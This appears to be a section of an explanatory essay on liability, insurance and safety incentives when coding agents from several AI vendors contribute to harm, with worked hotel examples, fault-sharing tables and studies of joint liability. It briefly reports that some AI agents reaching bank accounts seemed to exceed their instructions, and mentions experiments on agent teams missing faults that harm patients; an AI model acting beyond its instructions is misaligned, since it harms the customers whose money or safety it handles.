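Suppose the hotel's new code cancels a tour operator's rooms for the summer, and the hotel owes the operator $1,000,000. In the past year the hotel paid $50,000 to the coding agent's vendor and $20,000 to the reviewing agent's vendor, and each vendor caps its liability at that amount. Everyone accepts that the coding agent's vendor bears 50% of the fault, the reviewing agent's vendor 30% and the hotel 20%.

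| Party | Share according to fault | Share after the caps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agent's vendor | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Reviewing agent's vendor | $300,000 | $20,000 |
| Hotel | $200,000 | $930,000 |

The hotel recovers at most $70,000, or 7% of the loss, even though both agents were at fault. Better evidence would hardly help. If an expert showed that the coding agent deserved 70% of the blame instead of 50%, its vendor would still pay $50,000.

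The hotel might not get even that much, because both vendors would probably argue that compensation owed to a tour operator is an indirect loss, which their terms exclude. Even if it did, a $60,000 expert report would use up most of the money.

Anthropic and OpenAI also require customers to arbitrate disputes. If one agent came from each company, the hotel would normally have to bring two separate cases. Each vendor could blame the other's agent, and if each arbitrator accepted that argument, the hotel would get nothing. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers might never find out which agent had failed.

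A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, or a duty on the vendor to keep logs and hand them over after an accident. A small firm that signs up online has little chance of this, but it can try to pass the loss on. If the hotel had capped its own liability to the tour operator at $100,000, the operator would have borne the other $900,000. The hotel would have owed $100,000 and could still have recovered up to $70,000 from the vendors.

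### Victims who never accepted the terms

Vendors can't use contracts with their customers to cap their liability to other people. Marta never agreed to vendor Y's terms, so she could sue Y for her whole loss if she had a valid claim. In the EU, no contract could limit a product liability claim like hers.

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose such cases. It does suggest that the company doesn't regard its customer terms as full protection against liability.

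### JPMorgan's warning to its customers

In *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, Hong (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, explained the policy on an earnings call on 13 October 2026. According to ActuIA, the bank warned customers that they would bear any financial loss if they gave an agent their login details.

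It is less clear whether any contract includes this term. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), which relays a social media post, quotes Dimon as saying only that responsibility "could shift". Hong quotes the bank's statement to Fortune, which is about blocking agents and doesn't mention losses. None of these reports quotes a clause from a customer agreement.

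In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act would restrict such a clause. It limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised transfers, and a bank can't make them waive that protection. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the login details to the person who made it. It is unclear whether an AI agent or its vendor would count as a "person" under this exception, or whether it would cover transfers made by an agent that ignored its instructions.

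EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some AI agents had reached customers' accounts and seemed to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Under OpenAI's terms, users are responsible for their agents' transactions and should raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. If an agent paid the wrong bill, the customer would go to the bank, which might say the customer must bear the loss. The German bank Scalable Capital limits this risk. According to Hong, it lets customers connect AI assistants, but customers must approve every trade and the assistants can't withdraw money.

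### Insurance that excludes AI

A company's general liability insurance usually covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. Professional liability insurance covers clients' financial losses from poor work. In the past, few of these policies mentioned AI, so insurers could have to pay for AI-related losses they had not considered when they set the price.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can use them to remove general liability cover for injury and property damage, and the definition of generative AI includes systems that produce code. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported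 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

Under these exclusions, labels in a code history can affect whether an insurer pays. Company X's general liability policy would ordinarily cover Marta's ruined furniture. If X had accepted Verisk's exclusion, its insurer could cite a co-author line naming Y's agent as a reason not to pay. Since the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, X might be better off if its engineers had left the label out. A developer whose editor had credited Copilot by mistake might have to prove that no AI was involved. Companies therefore have an unfortunate incentive to omit labels, although a company that lied about its AI use when it applied for insurance could lose the whole policy.

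A harm with several causes is harder to classify. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol to make it fire more easily. He then drove off the road while hunting rabbits, and when the car hit a bump, the gun went off and injured a passenger. His home insurance excluded accidents arising from the use of a car. The California Supreme Court held that the home insurer had to pay because the careless filing was an independent cause that the policy covered.

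X could similarly argue that its engineers' failure to test with a sensor disconnected was a human mistake and therefore covered. The insurer would reply that the missing test would have done no harm without the AI-written fault, so the causes weren't independent. Berkley's wording seems broad enough to defeat X's argument in many cases.

### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers see AI as a new market. Munich Re has covered vendors' promises about the performance of their AI since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays if an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, but a single mistake would not be enough. In the Financial Times' example, the share of a chatbot's information that is correct falls from 95% to 85%.

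That condition would be a problem for the hotel, because one missing refund can cause a large loss in a month when the coding agent otherwise works as well as usual. The hotel would need a policy that covered individual mistakes, and an insurer would presumably charge more for it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1. Outside auditors check whether a vendor meets the standard, which includes regular technical testing and logs of the agent's actions. Before selling a policy, an insurer can use the tests to estimate how often an agent fails, and it can later use the logs to investigate claims. An insurer covering a deployer like the hotel would also want to know which systems the agent can change and whether a person has to approve the changes. Testing one vendor's agent alone doesn't reveal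 much about mistakes that arise when another vendor's agent edits the same code.

### Pricing one agent among several

Insurers have a reason to care about safety because they pay when it fails. They also see claims from many customers, so they could notice patterns that a single hotel would miss. American car insurers already compare losses by make and model, and a driver who chooses a model with fewer claims may pay less. If insurers could do the same with coding agents, a deployer would not have to rely on the vendor's account of how safe an agent is.

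Car insurers can do this because they know which car was in the crash. Suppose Y's agent leads to 20 claims a year per 1,000 customers, Z's leads to 10, and the average claim is $100,000. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, a fair premium would be $2,000 for a customer that uses only Y's agent and $1,000 for one that uses only Z's. But if the claims data record the cause only as "AI-written code", and the insurer doesn't know which agents its customers use, it can't tell the two groups of customers apart. If the groups were the same size, it would have to charge everyone $1,500.

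The insurer could sometimes work out the difference without tracing any individual claim. Suppose 1,000 customers get 80% of their AI-written code from Y and 20% from Z, and make 18 claims. Another 1,000 have the opposite mixture and make 12. If *a* is the number of claims per 1,000 customers that use only Y, and *b* is the number for Z, then:

*0.8a + 0.2b = 18*

*0.2a + 0.8b = 12*

The solution is a = 20 and b = 10. If every customer used the two agents equally, the insurer could learn only that a + b = 30 and couldn't tell how to divide the blame between them.

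This calculation assumes that each agent's mistakes add up, which isn't true of faults like the hotel's $1,800 deposit, where two edits that were each correct caused an error together. It could also make Z look safer only because careful companies prefer Z. The difference between 18 claims and 12 could easily be due to chance. An insurer with ten times as many customers would get a fairly reliable answer, but by the time it had found that many, both vendors would probably have replaced their models.

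Mistakes in software can also affect many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $13 million. If all the customers depend on one model that has a 1% chance of failing them all together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. A widely used agent can therefore be expensive to insure even if its average claim rate is low.

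Better investigation of individual claims would improve the data, but the vendors' liability caps give insurers less reason to investigate. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over its customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, along with any limits on that right. If the hotel's insurer paid the tour operator's $1,000,000 claim, it could recover no more than $70,000 from the two vendors, and finding out which agent was at fault might cost more than that. It would be cheaper for the insurer to require handoff logs as a condition of cover, so that the information already existed when a claim arrived.

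## Whether shared blame weakens vendors' incentives

Under some liability rules, sharing blame weakens vendors' incentives to build safe agents, because a vendor that expects to pay for only part of the harm its agent does gains less from preventing it. Each additional contributor to a work product then weakens every vendor's incentive further. Under other rules, this argument mostly fails.

### When a precaution pays

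Suppose a vendor is strictly liable, so it pays however careful it was. It can spend an amount *c* on a precaution, such as testing how its agent handles refunds. If it cares only about money, it will do so when

*q × s × Δp × L ≥ c*

where *q* is the chance that an investigation identifies the vendor's part in the harm, *s* is the share of the loss it then pays, *Δp* is the fall in the probability of harm, and *L* is the loss.

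Let the loss be $1,000,000, and let a $60,000 precaution cut the chance of it from 20% to 10%. The precaution prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so somebody ought to pay for it. Whether the vendor will depends on *q* and *s*:

| Chance of identification (*q*) | Share of loss (*s*) | Vendor's expected saving | Worth $60,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 1/2 | $50,000 | No |
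| 1/2 | 1 | $50,000 | No |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | $25,000 | No |

The vendor needs *q × s* to be at least 0.6. If five vendors split every loss equally, a precaution has to prevent losses of five times its cost before any of them will pay for it. Cheap precautions can still meet this condition. For example, a $10,000 test with the same effect would be worthwhile to a vendor with a one-fifth share.

A vendor can also lower *q* by keeping poor records. If investigators can always identify the vendor, it expects to pay $200,000 without the precaution and $160,000 with it, including the cost of the precaution. If it skips the precaution and keeps so few logs that investigators identify it only half the time, it expects to pay $100,000, even though the agent is no safer. Strict liability with weak tracing can therefore reward bad record-keeping more than safety.

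### Free riding between vendors

Economists call this free riding. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups whose members each choose how hard to work. Each member bears the full burden of any extra effort but receives only a fraction of the gain.

Suppose vendors Y and Z each have a $60,000 precaution available. The chance of a $1,000,000 loss is 30% if neither takes care, 20% if one does and 10% if both do. They are strictly liable and split any loss equally. Y's expected costs are:

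| | Z takes care | Z does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y takes care | $110,000 | $160,000 |
| Y does not | $100,000 | $150,000 |

Y saves $10,000 by skipping the precaution, whether or not Z takes it, and the same is true for Z. So both skip it and expect to pay $150,000 each, although they would expect to pay only $110,000 each if both took it.

No way of dividing the loss can give both vendors the full benefit of their own care, because the shares have to add up to 100%. Holmstrom's solution was to drop that requirement. If Y and Z each had to pay the full $1,000,000, one payment to the victim and the other to the state, each precaution would save its vendor $100,000. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that this doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk, but a large vendor is probably not very averse to the risk of a single claim of this size. The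 bigger obstacle is that courts normally award only the victim's loss.

### When only the careless pay

Under a negligence rule, a vendor that takes the $60,000 precaution owes nothing, even if harm follows. If it skips the precaution, it expects to pay 20% of $1,000,000, or $200,000. If it bears only half the liability, it still expects to pay $100,000, which is more than the precaution costs, so it takes care. It stops taking the precaution only when *q × s* falls below 0.3, half the threshold under strict liability.

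The difference is that care now removes the vendor's liability completely, where under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, extended this to several wrongdoers and concluded that if the law sets the standard of care correctly, everyone will meet it, however courts divide losses between careless parties. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, proves this by contradiction. For Y and Z, the proof is as follows.

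If both vendors are careless, their expected liability totals $300,000, while care would cost them $120,000 in total. At least one of them would therefore do better to take care, however a court divides the liability. If a court would charge Y 90% and Z 10%, Y expects to pay $270,000 and spends $60,000 on care to avoid it. Z's expected share of $30,000 is too small to make it careful. But once Y takes care, Z is the only careless party and would owe the whole of any loss, which is $200,000 on average, so Z takes care too.

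This depends on the last careless party paying for everything. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998), a survey that covers the pair's own work from 1989, describes a model in which two firms dump waste in the same landfill. Under several liability, a careless firm pays in proportion to the waste it dumped, and nobody pays the careful firm's portion, so the careless firm escapes part of the damage it caused and dumps too much. Joint and several liability makes the careless firm pay that portion too, and both firms take proper care. Under strict liability, the two rules have the same effect as long as both firms can pay, and the firms dump too much under either rule.

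How much this matters for AI vendors depends on how courts divide the loss. A jury that divides it by fault should assign none to a careful vendor, so a vendor that was the only careless party would pay for the whole loss, even under several liability. Dividing the loss by commits or lines of code would bring back the landfill problem, though it may look more objective. A careless vendor could reduce its share by pointing to all the sound code that other agents wrote.

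The strong incentive in the simple example comes partly from the court's inability to tell which accidents the precaution would have prevented. The precaution cuts the chance of harm from 20% to 10%, so half of the accidents for which a careless vendor pays would have happened anyway. If a court could identify those accidents, the but-for test would excuse the vendor from liability for them. The vendor's expected liability would fall to $100,000, or $50,000 at a half share, and it would skip the precaution.

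### What a court needs to know

For negligence to work this way, the court has to find out which vendors took part, what precautions each took, and what a careful vendor would have done. Vendors also need to know that standard beforehand, or they can't aim for it.

Landes and Posner assumed that courts had this information, and Golding examined what happens when they don't. If the parties are as uncertain as the court, and the court's errors are not too large, it can usually still find a standard that produces the right amount of care. If the parties know more than the court, the results depend on whether a party that paid can recover part of the money from the others. Golding found that allowing this can lead to better results than leaving the loss with whoever the victim sued. AI vendors will normally know more than the court because they have their own test results and session logs.

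The court does not have to be especially accurate for the vendor to take care. Suppose it holds a careless vendor liable half the time and a careful one a quarter of the time. Skipping the precaution then costs an expected $100,000, while taking it costs $60,000 plus a quarter of $100,000, or $85,000, so the vendor takes it. But if the court holds careful vendors liable half the time too, taking the precaution costs $110,000 and skipping it still costs $100,000. The vendor then skips it, as it would under strict liability with *q* at one half.

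Y's records of its testing before release can show whether Y was careful, even if they don't show who wrote a particular line. Carelessness should therefore be easier to prove than authorship, at least once Y is in court. The standard of care is less clear, since the industry's norms are still forming. Ryan Calo nevertheless told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

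Jurors may also misjudge each party's share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans two invented cases each, from a set that included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI system, and the system itself. Thirty-six percent assigned some of it to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked for a new division.

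Some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the researchers counted. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a similar tendency to hold the human member of a mixed team responsible. When blame moves to a customer's employee, the vendor's share falls. Under a negligence rule, a vendor in the example would stop taking care once its share fell below 30%.

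Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves, which usually reduces the award with or without joint and several liability. Participants rarely changed their findings enough to cross a legal threshold when they learned how the rules turned percentages of blame into money, so there is little sign that jurors would undermine such a change.

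### Vendors that cannot pay

Even a perfect court can't collect money that a vendor doesn't have. Shavell observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000.

A start-up vendor with $400,000 in assets wouldn't spend $60,000 on the precaution under strict liability, because doing so would reduce its expected payment by only $40,000 (10% of $400,000). Under negligence it would spend the money, because carelessness would carry an expected payment of $80,000 (20% of $400,000). Shavell likewise found the problem milder under negligence, though it doesn't disappear. With less than $300,000 in assets, this vendor would be careless under both rules.

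Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates injurers who can't pay from those who aren't identified. The two groups respond differently to a larger loss. If the possible loss doubled to $2,000,000, precautions would save a solvent vendor with a 50% chance of being identified $100,000, so it would now take care, while the start-up would still save only $40,000.

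A contractual liability cap has the same effect as a shortage of assets. If a vendor's terms limit its liability to the hotel to $50,000, carelessness costs it at most 20% of the cap, or $10,000, even when everyone agrees its agent was the only cause. For claims by customers, the cap probably weakens the vendor's incentive to be careful far more than the presence of other makers does.

Under joint and several liability, one party's insolvency can cause another's, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose Y and Z have caused a loss that will be $1,000,000 unless Y spends $60,000 on a recovery tool that would limit it to $800,000. Both are strictly liable, Z is bankrupt, and Y has $600,000. Under joint and several liability, Y loses everything with or without the tool, so it has no reason to buy it. Under several liability with equal shares, the tool cuts Y's bill from $500,000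 to $400,000, so Y buys it. If Y were richer, the advantage would reverse, because joint and several liability would make Y consider the whole loss.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that it tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken care if they can't. Requiring a minimum level of assets can also keep out small firms whose products would have been worth having, perhaps including an AI start-up with a good agent but little money.

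### Who should face the loss

The deployer can prevent harm too. Suppose the hotel could write its own payment tests for $40,000, and that this also lowers the chance of a $1,000,000 loss to outsiders by ten percentage points. Under strict liability, with equal shares between the hotel and one vendor, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Does the vendor take care? | Does the hotel take care? |
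| --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability, both can pay | No | Yes |
| Joint and several liability, both can pay | No | Yes |
| Several liability, hotel has no money | No | No |
| Joint and several liability, hotel has no money | Yes | No |
| Vendor alone pays everything | Yes | No |
| Hotel alone pays everything | No | Yes |

If one designated party must pay for all the harm and has waived its right to recover a share from the other party, the designated party has the right incentive, but the other party has no reason to be careful unless it has promised to be. If the designated party can recover a share afterwards, the result is much the same as joint and several liability.

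Security writer Bruce Schneier would make deployers answer for their agents. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he warns that if businesses could blame faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace employees with AI just to escape liability. Air Canada lost when it argued that its website's chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was responsible for its own actions. Schneier's warning is a strong argument for making the hotel repay its guests, but it leaves open how much the vendor should owe the hotel.

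*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues for including vendors. When several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that exempts one of them from liability can lead that party to invest too little in prevention. In the paper's example, a supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. Tom's position at the hotel is similar.

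But a vendor's weak incentive may do no harm when either party's precaution would be enough. If the hotel's payment test and the vendor's refund test would catch the same fault, it makes sense to pay only for the $40,000 one. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) calls such precautions substitutes, and gives the example of a contractor who supervises less when a subcontractor is careful. Precautions can also be complements, where one person's care makes another's more worthwhile. The paper concludes that the effect of limiting joint and several liability on total care cannot be predicted from theory.

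Who can monitor whom also matters. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party can monitor and control the others, like a main contractor on a building site, and proportionate shares where the parties act independently. The hotel chose both agents and can decide what each may change, so it resembles the main contractor. The two vendors may not even know that their agents are working on the same code. Making each vendor liable for the other's mistakes would protect victims but give neither much new power to prevent harm. A company whose agent recruits other agents is more like the main contractor.

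### Bargaining, reputation and scale

A hotel that has to pay for accidents will pay more for a safer agent. That higher price should give the vendor some of the hotel's incentive to prevent accidents, in addition to any liability the vendor has.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The supplier chooses how much safety data to collect, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then decide whether to do more safety training themselves. The supplier still invests in safety, because a safer model earns higher fees. But it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because it receives only part of the value it creates. The firms would collectively gain by paying it to invest more, but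 each bargains separately.

The shortfall can be large. Tsoy's formulas imply that the supplier collects about a quarter of the ideal amount of data if it charges a flat subscription fee, it and each firm have equal bargaining power, the data's usefulness to the firms grows with the square root of its quantity, and the firms also do their own training. The firms then make up the difference, so their chatbots are no more dangerous than they would otherwise have been, but the safety costs more. If the firms do no training of their own, the shortfall remains.

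Tsoy also found that making the supplier liable gave similar results, presumably because the fee adjusts, which gives some support to the view that contracts can offset a bad liability rule. But firms in the model know how much the supplier has invested before they bargain, whereas a hotel usually can't see how thoroughly a vendor has tested its agent, and it can't negotiate the standard terms. The main model also has only one supplier and leaves out catastrophic harms. Tsoy contrasts these results with a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety regulation could backfire and reduce investment, so even the direction of some effects depends on the assumptions.

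Reputation may be a stronger incentive, because caps don't limit it and two vendors can both lose customers over the same accident. The vendor in the earlier example, which pays half of each loss, saves $50,000 by taking care. If public blame for an accident would cost it $300,000 in future profits, and the public would learn of its part half the time, care saves it another $15,000. The total of $65,000 justifies the $60,000 precaution. But this works only if customers blame the right vendor. Claude's reputation was at stake over Moonwell because its name was in the commit, although nobody has shown that it wrote the faulty price. If vendors' reputations suffer about equally whether or not their agents were careful, vendors may as well remove their labels as improve their agents.

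The most convincing reply to the blame-diffusion argument is that a vendor with many customers can still gain from preventing faults when it pays for only a fraction of the losses. Suppose a vendor has 5,000 customers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $100,000 to the same kind of fault. A $60,000 test that halves the risk prevents $250,000 of expected losses. If investigators identify the vendor only half the time and it then pays half the loss, the test still saves it an expected $62,500, slightly more than the test costs. A vendor with 500 customers would not pay for the test even if it bore every loss in full, because the test would prevent only $25,000 of expected losses.

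Having more customers doesn't strengthen a vendor's incentive to take precautions that it has to pay for on every job. Suppose a second model could check all changes for $40 per customer per year and would halve the same risk, preventing $50 of expected losses per customer. For the vendor to recover the cost, *q × s* would have to be at least 0.8, whether the vendor had 500 customers or five million. Shared blame is therefore most likely to discourage expensive checking of individual tasks, and least likely to discourage a large vendor from fixing a known fault in its model.

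Repeated accidents also make a vendor easier to identify. If forty companies suffer the same fault and Y's agent is the only one that all of them used, the pattern points to Y even if each company's own investigation was inconclusive. But somebody has to collect the forty reports, and companies have reasons not to disclose them.

### Can labels show which vendor is safer?

Customers could reward the safer vendor if they could compare fault rates, and public code histories seem to offer a way. Count the commits that name each agent, count how many caused trouble, and divide. The answer can easily be backwards:

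| | Payment code | Web pages | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y's agent | 24 faults in 800 commits (3%) | 2 in 200 (1%) | 26 in 1,000 (2.6%) |
| Z's agent | 8 in 200 (4%) | 12 in 800 (1.5%) | 20 in 1,000 (2%) |

Y's agent is better at both kinds of work, but looks worse overall because customers trust it with the harder kind. An analyst can correct for this if the record shows how hard each task was, but it usually doesn't.

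Missing labels can distort vendors' fault rates if careful developers are more likely to turn them off. If people removed labels at random, the counts of faults and commits would shrink together, and the rates would change little. Reviewers may also search labelled code harder and find more faults in it. A detector can't reliably identify unlabelled agent commits when it mistakes people's commits for agents'. In the Linux kernel, the label is now just "LLM", which doesn't distinguish one vendor from another.

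A fairer method is to assign similar tasks to two agents at random. A company would need about 3,800 tasks for each agent to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% fault rate from a 3% one. The software company that He and colleagues studied could have completed that many tasks within months, but the hotel could not.

Public labels are still useful for finding possible victims of a known fault, but using them to rank vendors would probably mislead more than it helped.

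### Evidence from doctors and accidents

Between 1989 and 2001, a number of American states changed how they divide losses between wrongdoers, which allows a test of some of this theory. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) used records of millions of births to see how doctors responded. Under the reforms they studied, a victim could collect the whole loss from a defendant only if that defendant was at least 50% responsible. They compared births before and after each change, allowing for differences between counties and for each state's trend.

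Limiting joint and several liability made births safer, so such liability does not always encourage care. Caesarean sections fell by about 7%, and complications that doctors can sometimes prevent fell by about 13%. Complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position, did not change. Caps on damages for pain and suffering, by contrast, raised caesareans by about 5% and preventable complications by about 6%.

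Currie and MacLeod explain this by noting that a hospital has more money than a doctor, so under the old rule it could end up paying for the doctor's mistakes as well as its own. Limiting the rule tied doctors' liability more closely to their own conduct. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a large vendor paying for a small vendor's mistakes. The result for damage caps is at least as relevant, because vendors cap their own liability at low amounts.

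The analogy is loose, though. Insurance covered nearly all of what doctors owed, and their premiums didn't depend on their individual records, so Currie and MacLeod think doctors mainly feared the lawsuit and the harm to their reputation. States often passed several reforms at once, which makes their effects harder to separate. The reforms had no measurable effect on babies' health scores at birth. And a doctor and a hospital treat the same patient in the same building, while vendors may never learn that they shared a job.

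Other studies mostly point the same way. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Iizuka of hospital records from 1994 to 2007, which also found fewer preventable complications after joint-liability reform. Carvell and colleagues studied accidental deaths from 1981 to 2004, excluding car accidents and drug overdoses, and found that they fell after such reforms, mainly among young children and the elderly. In 2007, Rubin and Shepherd had found no significant effect on accidental deaths. Carvell and colleagues say the results differ chiefly because they excluded overdoses, which seldom lead to lawsuits, and adjusted for state trends. Their result depends on these choices, so it deserves some caution.

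There appears to be no direct evidence on AI vendors, but recent experiments test free riding among the agents themselves. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) puts language models in a game where an agent can keep its own reward or give up reward to uncover a danger facing someone else and post an anonymous warning. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) has agents build a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients, and records whether any of them tests the finished program and what they do when they discover that it harms patients. Both experiments could help explain why a team of agents misses a fault, but they can't show how much a company spends on safety when it expects to share liability.

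Currie and MacLeod's method would be hard to apply to vendors. A doctor in Texas works under Texas law, so a change in that law should affect births in Texas and not elsewhere. But a vendor sells the same agent in every state. If Texas changed its law and the vendor responded by testing more, the agent would improve everywhere, and a comparison between states would not detect the effect.
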